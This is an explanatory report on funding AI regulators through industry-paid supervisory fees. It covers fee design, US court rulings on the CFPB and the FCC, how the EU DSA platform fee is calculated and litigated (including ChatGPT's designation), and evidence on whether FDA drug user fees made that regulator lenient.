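# Industry-paid supervisory fees as a way to fund AI regulators

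## What is a supervisory fee, and why make firms pay for their own regulator?

A supervisory fee is a compulsory charge that firms in an industry pay to fund the public body that oversees them. Some laws call it a levy or an assessment. Banks, drug makers and electricity suppliers pay such fees in many countries. The European Union charges one to very large online platforms, and New York will charge one to large AI developers from 1 January 2027. The main alternative is an appropriation, which is money that a legislature grants to a public body, usually one year at a time.

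Fees are a common way to pay for regulation. In 2021 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, surveyed 57 economic regulators in sectors such as energy, water, transport and telecoms. According to the OECD's *Financial resources*, half were funded by fees alone, 28% by the national budget alone, and 22% by a mix. Many of these regulators oversee utilities, whose revenues are fairly steady and whose customers cannot easily leave, so the survey is stronger evidence that fees can work than that they would suit a young, fast-changing industry.

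### Fee, tax, fine and appropriation

The supervisory fee is most similar to the user fee, which a firm pays for something the regulator does for it, such as reviewing a drug application. But a firm owes a supervisory fee simply because it belongs to the regulated group, even if it asks the regulator for nothing. US law blurs this distinction by calling some annual charges "user fees" too. Most of the fee-funded regulators in the OECD survey charge periodic fees based on revenue or activity, and 19% charge for specific acts such as processing a licence application.

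A fine punishes a breach of the rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that polices consumer lending, keeps its fines in a separate fund, mainly to compensate victims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2025). A single penalty from the bank Wells Fargo in 2023 was $1.7 billion, more than twice what the Bureau drew for its operations the following year. If an agency could spend such money on itself, it would have an obvious reason to impose large and frequent fines.

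The line between a fee and a tax is much harder to draw. Under a 1974 US precedent, a fee buys the payer a benefit that the rest of society does not share, while a tax benefits the public at large. Supervision does both, since a bank needs its charter to operate and everyone gains from a sound banking system. In the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan called the distinction "a morass" and used bank regulators' charges to show why. A more practical test is whether the money covers only the cost of supervision. If it does, the charge works like a fee. By that test, some existing fees are partly taxes, since fee revenue at 38% of the OECD's fee-funded regulators can go to other purposes, usually the central government budget.

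"Appropriation" has a wider meaning in US constitutional law than in everyday budget talk. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024), the Supreme Court defined an appropriation as a law that authorises spending from a specified source of public money for designated purposes. A permanent fee law can meet that definition without an annual vote.

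### The total, the allocation key and control of the money

Every fee law has to settle how much to raise, how to divide the bill, and who controls the proceeds.

Four in five of the OECD's fee-funded regulators work under cost recovery, the rule that fees may cover only the cost of supervision. Since the regulator must estimate its costs in advance, it will collect too much in some years and too little in others, so the law needs a rule for handling surpluses and shortfalls. Latvia's utilities regulator keeps surpluses in a Treasury account, and once the account exceeds 25% of total fee revenue, the excess is deducted from firms' payments. Ireland's utilities regulator carries each year's surplus or shortfall into the next year's levy and sets aside a contingency fund for, among other things, legal challenges. Lawmakers may also set a ceiling on total fees, or a fee cap, which limits what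 any one firm pays. If a fee cap reduces what the largest firms pay, either the other firms must pay more or the regulator will have less money than it needs.

The allocation key is the measure, such as revenue or number of users, used to divide the total among firms. Each firm's bill is the total multiplied by its share of that measure. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, uses revenue for the charge at issue in *Consumers' Research*. That charge pays for subsidised phone and internet service, not supervision, but it is calculated in the same way. Each quarter the FCC divides the fund's projected expenses by the carriers' total projected revenue. For the first quarter of 2022 the result was 25.2%, so a carrier expecting $10 million of relevant revenue owed $2.52 million. Because the total is fixed, anything that lowers one firm's bill raises everyone else's,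 which gives firms a reason to fight over the measure.

The legislature, a ministry or the regulator itself can control the fee. Among fee-funded regulators in the OECD survey, 43% set the level of the fee themselves, 45% propose it to a parliament or a government body, and 12% have no direct part in the decision. Three in four collect the money themselves. The OECD advises against letting a regulator set its own cost-recovery fee without arm's-length oversight. It also sees a problem with ministers setting the fee where the state owns companies in the sector, because the minister then has an interest in keeping the fee low. Even fee-funded regulators rarely avoid budget approval. Across the whole survey, 91% of regulators submit their costs and resources to a legislature or budget authority before each budget cycle.

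### The case for fees and the case against

The simplest argument for a fee is fairness. Firms profit from the activity that makes oversight necessary, so they should pay for that oversight instead of taxpayers.

Fee income can also grow with the industry. A charge set as a fixed share of revenue brings in more money as the sector grows, without a new vote, but less in a slump. Some fee-funded regulators lost income during the COVID-19 pandemic. Under strict cost recovery, somebody has to approve a larger budget before fee income can grow, but the firms' ability to pay tends to grow along with the regulator's work.

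A standing fee also protects a regulator from a hostile legislature. Annual appropriations give the US Congress a regular chance to cut an agency's money or forbid it to write a particular rule, and either chamber can block funding by doing nothing. With a standing fee, the money keeps coming until lawmakers pass a law to stop it.

The CFPB's troubles suggest that this protection is real but incomplete. The Bureau is funded from the earnings of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, rather than by industry fees, so it too stands outside annual appropriations. But its funding has a statutory ceiling, and in 2025 Congress cut that year's ceiling by 46%, from $823 million to $446 million, according to a Congressional Research Service report updated in June 2026. Within the executive branch, Russell Vought, the Bureau's acting director, also declined to request new money and ran down its reserves,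 and the Justice Department argued that the Bureau could not lawfully request any while the Federal Reserve was running at a loss. In December 2025 a federal judge called this theory an "unsupported and transparent attempt to starve" the Bureau (Fortune, 2025). *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reports a September 2026 ruling that the attempt was unlawful and unconstitutional, in line with decisions by two other judges. The Bureau was vulnerable because it received money only when its own director asked for it. A fee that firms must pay and the regulator must collect does not depend on such a request, although an unwilling director could still leave the money unspent.

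If elected representatives cannot easily cut a regulator's funding, they cannot easily correct the regulator either. The Congressional Research Service notes that independence generally makes agencies less accountable to elected officials. How much this matters depends on how much policy the regulator makes. A body that checks paperwork against a detailed statute needs less supervision from politicians than one that writes the rules.

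Firms may pass the fee on to their customers. The National Taxpayers Union's *Supreme Court Rules Against Taxpayers, Approves Double Delegation of Tax Authority* complains that the FCC's charge appears as a separate line on Americans' monthly phone bills. Belgium charged consumers by design. Until the end of 2021, they paid a surcharge on the electricity and gas they used, and companies in the supply chain passed the money to the energy regulator. This only partly weakens the fairness argument, because people who use the regulated service still pay for its oversight and people who don't use it pay nothing.

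Small firms have a stronger objection. If ten firms split a $10 million budget equally, each owes $1 million, which is 0.1% of revenue for a firm with $1 billion in sales and 10% for one with $10 million. Basing each firm's share on its revenue removes most of the problem. Exempting firms below a certain size removes the rest, but leaves fewer firms to pay for the regulator.

The OECD's survey offers little support for mixing fees with public money as a compromise. Of the regulators with mixed funding, 41% said they had had too little money over the previous five years, a considerably higher share than among those with a single source. The OECD warns that this is only a correlation. It also sent out the questionnaire in January 2021, when the pandemic was squeezing some regulators' budgets, so the figure is weak evidence against mixed funding.

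### Regulatory capture and the source of the money

The most serious objection to fees is that a regulator will go easy on an industry that funds it. Economists treat this as a case of regulatory capture. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* defines capture as the process in which firms sway and manipulate their supervisors' decisions, drawing on *Regulatory Capture*, Dal Bó's (2006) review of the theory and evidence. The review covers several channels of influence, including revolving doors (officials who move between the agency and the industry), lobbying through the supply of information, and coercive pressure. All of these can affect a regulator that has never received money from industry.

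Scholars disagree about how common capture is. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries obtain regulation for themselves and that it works mainly to their advantage. Carrigan and Coglianese describe the influence of this claim in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Moss and Carpenter, reviewing later empirical work, find that the more extreme diagnoses of capture are no longer supported by compelling evidence and that capture comes in degrees. If they are right, it makes more sense to ask which features of a fee raise the risk of capture than whether fees cause it.

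A fee could make a regulator lenient by making it afraid of losing payers. If each firm's payment adds to the budget, a strict regulator loses income whenever a firm closes, moves abroad or, as some American banks can, switches to a different supervisor. This danger largely disappears if the law fixes the total and divides it among the remaining firms, but some of it persists when there are few payers. If one of four equal payers leaves, the bill for each of the other three rises by a third, and they would probably blame the regulator. With a hundred payers, the rise would be about 1%.

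Firms can bargain over the terms of the fee without threatening to leave. If a fee law expires every few years, as the law behind US drug fees does, the agency needs it renewed, and the industry can ask for something in return for its support. Bargaining can also happen when the regulator collects the fee. Albania's water regulator, faced with slow courts, meets the managers of utilities that have not paid and agrees a contract on how they will settle the debt. This may well be the fastest way to get the money, but it means the regulator is negotiating over its own income with companies whose conduct it has to judge.

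A regulator has the most direct incentive to be lenient when its income rises with approvals. Under a law of 1789, US customs collectors could charge merchants 20 cents for every permit to land goods. The same law also gave collectors in the largest ports an incentive to be strict, by paying them half a percent of the duties they took in. The Academy for Educational Development (2013), writing about energy regulators, offers the sensible test that a funding scheme promotes independence if the money arrives whatever the regulator decides. An annual levy on every firm meets this test, but a charge on each licence granted does not. A charge on each application, granted or not, partly meets it, because a regulator with a reputation for refusing may receive fewer applications.

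Appropriations are open to capture too, and a fair comparison with fees has to include that risk. An industry that wants a weaker regulator can lobby the legislators who write the agency's budget, and the powers that let Congress discipline the agency then serve the industry. Trade associations for payday lenders and similar businesses brought the 2024 case against the CFPB's funding, arguing that both chambers of Congress should have to agree periodically on the Bureau's money. This is weak evidence of what they wanted from Congress, because they were trying to overturn a rule they disliked and would presumably have used any argument available.

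### What US law allows

That case concerned the Constitution's Appropriations Clause, which lets money leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". The lenders' associations argued that a permanent right to draw money, in an amount the agency chose, was not such an appropriation, and a federal appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation need only identify a source of public money and a purpose. Congress had determined the amount by setting a ceiling, much as the first Congress did when it granted sums "not exceeding" some figure. The agency's right to draw money had no end date, but the Constitution sets an explicit time limit only on appropriations for the army.

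The CFPB is not funded by industry, but the reasoning extends to regulators that are. Thomas relied on the early Customs Service and Post Office, which were funded by fees and postage without an annual vote. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought that the clause requires real legislative control over where money comes from and where it goes. He distinguished those two agencies from the Bureau partly because Congress had specified the customs fees in detail and required surplus fees to go to the Treasury. A fee law with a clear schedule and a rule for surpluses would therefore seem easier to defend than the CFPB's funding was.

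*Consumers' Research* dealt with a different problem, whether Congress may let an agency decide how much an industry pays. The advocacy group of that name argued that the FCC's charge was a tax and that Congress had to set a rate or a numerical limit itself. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. For both fees and taxes, Congress must supply an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and boundaries on the agency's power. The statute told the FCC to collect contributions "sufficient" to support its programmes. Kagan read the word as both a floor and a ceiling, which limited the FCC because the statute also specified whom the programmes should serve and what kinds of service they could fund. A numerical limit might add nothing, since Congress could set one too high to restrain the FCC, such as $5 trillion. The majority also accepted that a private company could prepare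 the calculations, since the FCC appoints the company's board and has the final say on the figures.

Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent treated the charge as a tax whose rate the legislature must set, as SCOTUSblog reported. Thomas, who had written the 2024 opinion, joined the dissent, so support on the Court for agency-set charges is slightly narrower than support for standing funding. The two rulings would probably allow a federal AI regulator to charge a permanent levy equal to the cost of supervision and calculate the amount each year, if Congress defined with some care what the supervision covers. The limits in both cases bind Congress, so a state levy such as New York's has to satisfy the state's own constitution on these points.

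## How does the EU's fee on very large platforms work, and why did a court annul it?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a 2022 EU law on how online services deal with illegal content and other risks to their users. Its strictest duties apply to very large platforms, which are online platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify and supervises them. Article 43 makes the companies pay for that supervision through an annual fee. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the services it supervises, so the fee now applies to a company whose main business is AI.

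### How the Commission calculates the fee

Article 43, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, outlines the rules. The Commission's estimate must take account of the previous year's costs, each fee must be proportionate to the service's number of users, and no company may pay more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the preceding financial year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out the details. It is a delegated act, a general rule by which the Commission supplements an EU law. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block such an act.

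To calculate the fee, the Commission first estimates each year what supervision will cost the following year. It counts staff at an average cost per full-time post and adds expenses such as studies, outside experts and software. It then subtracts any surplus from an earlier year, or adds any shortfall, and publishes an overview of the estimate by 30 June.

Next, the Commission divides the total among the services by their average monthly active recipients, the DSA's term for EU users in a typical month. A service with 45 to 54.9 million users has a weight of 1, and the weight rises by 0.2 for every further ten million users. A service that was under supervision for only part of the year counts for that part. If E is the estimated cost, U the user weight and T the fraction of the year, then:

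fee before the cap = E × (U × T) ÷ (the sum of U × T for all services)

A company with several very large services, such as Google or Meta, pays the sum of their fees.

The last step caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide profit in the previous year, or of its group's profit if the group has consolidated accounts. A company that made a loss has a cap of zero. The Commission divides any amount above the caps among the companies still below theirs, using the same weights, and repeats this until the full amount is allocated. If a company withholds its accounts, the Commission presumes that its fee is under the cap and doesn't reduce it.

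Press reports often present the fee's cap as its rate. A Reuters article by Foo, for example, says the fee "amounts to 0.05%" of net income, while Euronews (2025) correctly describes the figure as an upper limit. An invented example with three firms and costs of €20 million shows how much the difference matters.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU users | 250 million | 150 million | 100 million |
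| Worldwide profit | €50 billion | €10 billion | loss |
| Fee by users alone | €10 million | €6 million | €4 million |
| Cap | €25 million | €5 million | €0 |
| Final fee | €15 million | €5 million | €0 |

The caps remove €1 million from B's fee and all €4 million of C's. Only A is still below its cap, so it pays the extra €5 million. If 0.05% were the rate instead of the cap, A would pay €25 million and B €5 million, and the Commission would collect €30 million for work that costs €20 million.

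Sometimes the redistribution takes more than one round. Suppose B earned €14 billion, so its cap is €7 million. Only C is over its cap at first, and its €4 million is split between A and B in the ratio of their weights, 5 to 3. That raises B's fee to €7.5 million, so the Commission cuts it to €7 million and moves the extra €0.5 million to A, which pays €13 million. The method fails only if every firm reaches its cap. If A earned €20 billion in the original example, the three firms together could pay no more than €15 million, and the Regulation has no rule for covering the remaining €5 million.

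The total depends on estimated costs, not on the number of payers, so the Commission loses no income if a strict decision drives a firm out of the EU and gains none by adding services to the list. The design is weaker at controlling the total, because the Commission itself estimates the costs it charges for. But it must enter the expected income in the EU's draft budget and report each year to the Parliament and the Council on what it charged and spent.

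### What the companies have paid

The European Commission charged €45.2 million in the first year, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). The later figures come from its 2025 and 2026 reports.

| Year of the charge | Year of the costs | Total charged | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2024 | €45.2 million | €45.8 million |
| 2024 | 2025 | €58.2 million | €42.6 million |
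| 2025 | 2026 | €54.8 million | not yet reported |

The first estimate was nearly exact, partly by luck, since the Commission spent €6.8 million less than planned on staff and €7.3 million more on everything else. In 2025 it overestimated its costs by €15.7 million, partly because it hired people later than planned. It must account for that surplus in its estimate for 2027, which is the basis for the fees due at the end of 2026.

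Because companies pay a year in advance, the fee could not fund the start of supervision. The EU budget covered the €26.1 million that the Commission spent on supervision through the end of 2023. Taxpayers still pay for DSA work that does not concern very large platforms, such as general guidance and help with enforcement against smaller services. This work cost €3.6 million in 2025.

The Regulation requires the annual report to give the amount of each provider's fee, but all three reports give only the total. For 2023, Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA* gives €22 million for Google, about €11 million for Meta and €3.9 million for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which together make up about four-fifths of the total. X and Amazon were due to pay nothing because they made losses in 2022, according to preliminary figures that BNN Bloomberg (2023) obtained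 from unnamed sources.

In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2024), Meta objected that loss-making companies pay nothing "even if they have a large user base or represent a greater regulatory burden". X is a good example of a greater regulatory burden, since the Commission opened an investigation of it in December 2023 and two years later gave it the first fine under the DSA. Meta's own fee was probably at its cap. The company reported net income of about $23.2 billion for 2022, and 0.05% of that is $11.6 million, or roughly €11 million. Redistribution may have raised Meta's fee to that level but could not have raised it further.

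### The Meta and TikTok judgments

The central issue in the lawsuits over the 2023 fees was how the Commission counted users. It took estimates from two market-data firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and applied one method to every service. It did not rely on the companies' own figures because they had counted in different ways and some had claimed that their data were confidential. The Commission described its method in an annex to each company's fee decision. Those decisions were implementing acts, which apply an existing EU rule, in this case to a named company.

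Meta and TikTok challenged their fee decisions in the General Court, which hears such cases first. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the companies' figures and, if these were incomplete, demanded more information. It also argued that the Commission had no power to set out a counting method in an implementing act.

On 10 September 2025 the General Court annulled the fee decisions for both companies. But in *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), it rejected TikTok's first argument. Fees depend on how many users a service has relative to the others, so the Commission had good reason to count users the same way for every service. The Regulation lists three sources of data: the companies' reports, information that the authorities request, and any other information available to the Commission. It does not rank them, so the Commission was free to choose the third.

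TikTok won on its second argument. Article 43 requires the Commission to set out the "detailed methodology" for the fees in a delegated act. The court called the method of counting users an "essential and indispensable element" of determining the fee, so it belonged in the delegated act. The act named three possible sources of data but did not explain how to calculate the number of users from them. The Commission must consult experts from every member state before adopting a delegated act, and the Parliament and the Council can then object to it. The Commission had avoided that scrutiny by putting the method in an annex to individual decisions.

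The Commission replied that a very detailed delegated act would be counterproductive, since the method might need updating every year. The judges answered that the DSA provides for delegated acts on user counts precisely because markets and technology change. The Commission also wanted to protect business secrets, but the annexed method did not contain any. Its worry about flexibility still seems reasonable, because a slower procedure is a real drawback in a fast-moving industry. But the counting rule determines how the fee is split between companies, which is a good reason to let elected bodies see it first.

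The companies did not get their money back. The court found fault only with how the Commission adopted the method, not with the duty to pay. An immediate refund to TikTok and other companies with similar claims could have left the Commission without the means to supervise anyone, even though the companies would in principle still have owed the fees. The Commission also could not have issued a replacement decision immediately, because it first needed a valid delegated act. The court therefore kept the effects of the annulled decisions in place until the Commission corrects the fault, for at most 12 months after the judgments become final. The press release *Digital Services Act* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) describes the same outcome for Meta.

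The judges found one sufficient reason to annul TikTok's fee decision, so they did not examine the rest of the company's case. They accepted the use of third-party data in principle but did not decide whether the Commission's method treated some platforms unfairly or fitted the DSA's legal definition of an active recipient. TikTok had publicly called the estimates "flawed". The court also left open whether the cap may depend on the profit of a whole group, whether the Commission may shift capped amounts onto other companies, which staff costs the fee may cover, and whether the Commission had given TikTok a proper hearing. A ruling against shifting capped amounts would do far more damage than the fault the court found, because the Commission would have to find other money to cover the loss-makers' shares.

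### The appeals and the newer cases

The Commission appealed the judgments instead of accepting them and writing its method into law. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that it could have written the method into either a new delegated act or an amendment to the existing Regulation. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment* dates the appeal in Meta's case to 20 November 2025, and MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reports appeals in both cases. A judgment under appeal is not final, so the 12 months have not started. Without the appeals, they would have ended around November 2026. As of early December 2026, it appears that the Commission has not adopted a new delegated act and that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has not ruled.

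The Commission has continued to charge the fee. It issued TikTok's next decision on 26 November 2025, less than three months after losing in court, and TikTok sued again in February 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *TikTok filed lawsuit seeking annulment of decision imposing supervisory fees* records. The Regulation required the 2026 decisions by 30 November, but no details seem to be public yet.

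Companies have brought more lawsuits each year, with two over the 2023 fees, three over the 2024 fees and six over the 2025 fees. All eleven were pending in March 2026. The latest group of companies includes Google, Amazon, the fashion retailer Zalando and Stripchat, a pornographic site that the Commission removed from its list of very large platforms during 2025. According to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026), the arguments concern group-wide profits as well as user numbers, so the courts may soon have to decide some of the questions left open in 2025. Amazon was due to pay nothing in 2023 but was contesting a fee two years later, which suggests that the cap can quickly stop protecting a company.

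None of this has interrupted the Commission's income so far. Every company paid its 2025 fee on time, including those that later sued. Only Meta paid its 2024 fee late, on 8 January 2025, eight days after the deadline, and it paid interest. The amounts are small for companies of this size, so they can easily pay first and sue later.

### ChatGPT and the loss-maker's exemption

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, also reported the designation of Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. That brought the list to 28 services, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

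The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites", and ChatGPT has been able to do this since it gained access to the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that both the Commission and OpenAI had applied the DSA's general rules for search engines to ChatGPT since 2024. OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly EU users of the search function, far above the threshold of 45 million. That figure excludes people who use ChatGPT only for other purposes, such as writing code, so a fee based on it would not rise with their number.

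With 159.1 million users, ChatGPT would have a weight of 3.2, more than three times that of a service just over the threshold. The fee starts to accrue four months after the Commission notifies the company. If OpenAI received its notice on the day of the announcement, the fee would start to accrue on 31 December 2026, and ChatGPT would count for at most one day of that year. The Commission would set ChatGPT's first full fee in November 2027, and the cap would depend on OpenAI's 2026 profit.

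OpenAI's audited accounts show a net loss of about $38.5 billion in 2025, up from $5.09 billion in 2024, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*, gives an operating loss of $20.92 billion for 2025 and attributes the gap between the operating and net losses to charges from OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit to a for-profit company. Asianet Newsable, citing the Financial Times, gives a 2025 loss of $8 billion without restructuring charges and other non-cash items.

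The cap depends on the profit or loss in the annual accounts, so the relevant figure is the net loss of $38.5 billion. All three figures for 2025 are losses, so any of them would give a cap of zero, but in another year the choice of figure could matter. A company with an operating loss of $20 billion and a one-off accounting gain of $25 billion would report a pre-tax profit of $5 billion and could owe a fee of up to about $2.5 million. Another company might advertise an adjusted profit, report a net loss after restructuring charges, and owe nothing.

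OpenAI will owe no fee in 2027 if it reports a net loss for 2026 and sends the Commission its accounts. In company documents from summer 2025, OpenAI expected an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028 and meaningful profits only by 2030 (Fortune, 2025). That plan may well be out of date, but under it OpenAI's fees for 2027, 2028 and 2029 would all be zero.

Other companies would pay ChatGPT's share in the meantime. Google would probably be one of them. It sells a competing chatbot but could not claim the same exemption for it, because the Commission looks at the whole group's profit. The cap protects companies that cannot afford the fee, but net income is a poor measure of ability to pay when a company is losing money because it invests heavily. OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $19.18 billion on research and development. A cap of 0.05% of revenue would have allowed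 a fee of up to about $6.5 million.

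## Has industry funding made drug and bank regulators lenient?

The EU first charged its platform fee in 2023, too recently to tell whether the fee affects how strictly the Commission treats the companies that pay it. Drug and bank regulators have charged fees for decades, and researchers have looked for signs that the fees made them lenient. The most closely studied case is the fee that drug makers pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which some proposals for AI regulators would copy.

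### How the US drug fee works

A company needs FDA approval to sell a new drug in the United States. By the early 1990s, approval took about two years, and patients' groups and drug makers had long complained that the agency was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies would pay fees that the FDA would use to hire reviewers, and in return the reviewers would work to deadlines.

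Companies pay a fee with each application and an annual "program fee" for drugs already approved. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, an application with clinical data costs $4,600,753, one without such data costs half as much, and the program fee is $416,857, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. In 1993 the application fee was $100,000. As in the EU, the regulator starts from a total. The FDA works out how much revenue it needs and divides that by the number of fees it expects to collect.

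The application fee pays for a decision, which may be a refusal. The FDA can meet its deadline by sending a letter that lists an application's deficiencies instead of approving the drug. The agency has aimed to complete 90% of reviews on time. The deadline has been six months for "priority" drugs, which are expected to improve significantly on existing treatments. For other drugs, it was 12 months at first and 10 months after the law was renewed in 1997.

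Congress also set a rule that stops lawmakers from replacing taxpayers' money with industry fees. The FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps the agency's appropriation above a set baseline, a condition that American Action Forum, a think tank, calls a "trigger". If Congress cut the appropriation below that baseline, the FDA would lose the fees as well.

Even with this protection, fees now provide most of the money for drug regulation. Ziaks, Koda and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* that fees supplied over 70% of the FDA's budget for human drugs in fiscal 2025. Fees make up about half the budget of the whole agency, which also oversees food and medical devices.

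The law expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate in private over how the agency will use the money, then send Congress the result in a "commitment letter". The FDA must also meet with patients, consumers and other members of the public, but Ziaks and colleagues describe these meetings as mainly listening sessions. In the round before the 2022 renewal, 45 of 54 participants in the public meetings had ties to the drug industry.

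The current law expires in September 2027. During talks in February 2026, industry representatives asked why the FDA's payroll spending had risen in a year of staff cuts, RAPS reported. This is useful scrutiny of a public budget, but it comes from the companies whose products the staff review. The FDA published the draft letter for 2028 to 2032 in August 2026 and took comments until 16 October, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). Congress still has to pass a new law for the FDA to keep collecting the fees, and BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, has promised to work for one by the deadline.

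### Why approvals became faster

Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. They attributed about two-thirds of the fall to the Act, mostly in its first five years. Reviews have since become faster still, with the median falling from 26.6 months before the Act to 9.9 months after a further law in 2012, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

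The Act introduced new money, a new source of money and deadlines at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of them made reviews faster. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that reviews shortened by 3.3 months for every 100 additional staff. They concluded that the amount of funding mattered much more than its source. If they are right, the same sum from taxpayers would have shortened reviews by about as much.

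The economist Mary Olson reached a different result in a 2004 study. She estimated that the user-fee law cut average review times by 34% even after accounting for the extra resources, according to *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026). Her estimate suggests that something besides staffing sped up reviews. But it includes the effect of the deadlines, so it doesn't show that the FDA was trying to please the companies that paid.

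Some evidence suggests that the fees did not make regulators favour particular firms. Larger and more research-intensive companies got faster reviews before the Act, and Olson found that this advantage shrank once the fees began. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith found no sign that large or politically active firms gained more from the Act than others. Neither result rules out leniency towards the whole industry, since every company benefits from a faster review.

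Speed is also a poor measure of leniency. A regulator might approve a drug sooner because it has more staff to read the same evidence, or because it asks for less evidence. Ten of the 15 studies that Forrest and colleagues reviewed used speed as their main outcome. Over half of the 15 came from research programmes led by Olson or the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, so the evidence depends heavily on a few people's data and methods.

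### Deadlines and drug safety

Safety problems that emerge after approval are a more direct measure. In "Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems" (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more of these problems. The FDA pointed out errors in the data. Carpenter acknowledged mistakes and revised the figures, but said that the FDA's records also contained errors and that the conclusion still held, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

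A larger, later study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), examined when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. The approval rate fell sharply after the deadline. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the peak in approvals moved with it, a shift that is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

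Carpenter and colleagues then compared the safety records of 337 drugs approved after the Act. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, were 3.27 times those for other drugs. For example, if 10% of other drugs received a new boxed warning, about 27% of the near-deadline drugs would. The near-deadline drugs also had 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. The researchers suspected that reviewers ran out of time at the last stage, when they settle the label and the plan for managing risks.

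This second result is much less certain. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study contained clear data errors and left out obvious confounding factors. With corrected data and additional controls, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety. All three worked for the FDA, so they were defending their own agency, but the errors they found in the 2008 data were real. A separate study of 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, summarised by Patient Care Online, again found more safety problems among near-deadline approvals. Deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approved drugs, and they may have made some approvals less careful.

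Regulators also rush approvals when they face no legal deadline. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that 15% of US approvals came in December, about twice the average for other months. The surge was even larger in their combined sample from Europe and Asia. In both the US and the EU, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects. The FDA's financial year ends in September, so a year-end budget target doesn't explain the pattern. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators were trying to finish pending work before the new year.

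None of these studies tests whether industry money makes a regulator lenient. Congress could attach the same deadlines to an agency funded entirely by taxpayers, and reviewers would probably rush there too. But the fees matter indirectly, because drug makers agreed to pay them in return for faster reviews, and missing the goals could put tens of millions of dollars at risk. The deadlines are better evidence of what an industry can get by bargaining than of how officials feel about whoever pays their salaries. The parties can also loosen the deadlines, and the 2026 draft letter would let the FDA extend a deadline once at its discretion.

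### What faster approval was worth

If the Act had made the FDA much more lenient, drugs approved after 1992 should have worse safety records than earlier ones. "Industry funding of the FDA" (2005) measured approval times and also compared withdrawals. A related working paper, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005), put the share of drugs withdrawn at about 2–3% both before and after the Act, with no statistically significant difference. This is reassuring, but withdrawals are so rare that a sample of several hundred drugs could miss a moderate increase.

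Boxed warnings are more common, and the studies disagree about them. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, some of whom worked for the FDA, found no significant difference in how often drugs approved before and after the Act received them. A 2014 article in *Health Affairs* by Cassie Frank and colleagues found that 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the Act received a new boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 21.2 of every 100 approved before it. Wolfe (2014), a coauthor of that article and a longtime critic of the industry, thought the fee programme had affected approvals, but blamed the accompanying laws and attitudes as well as the money. Before-and-after comparisons also reflect changes in the types of drugs approved and in how readily the FDA issues warnings.

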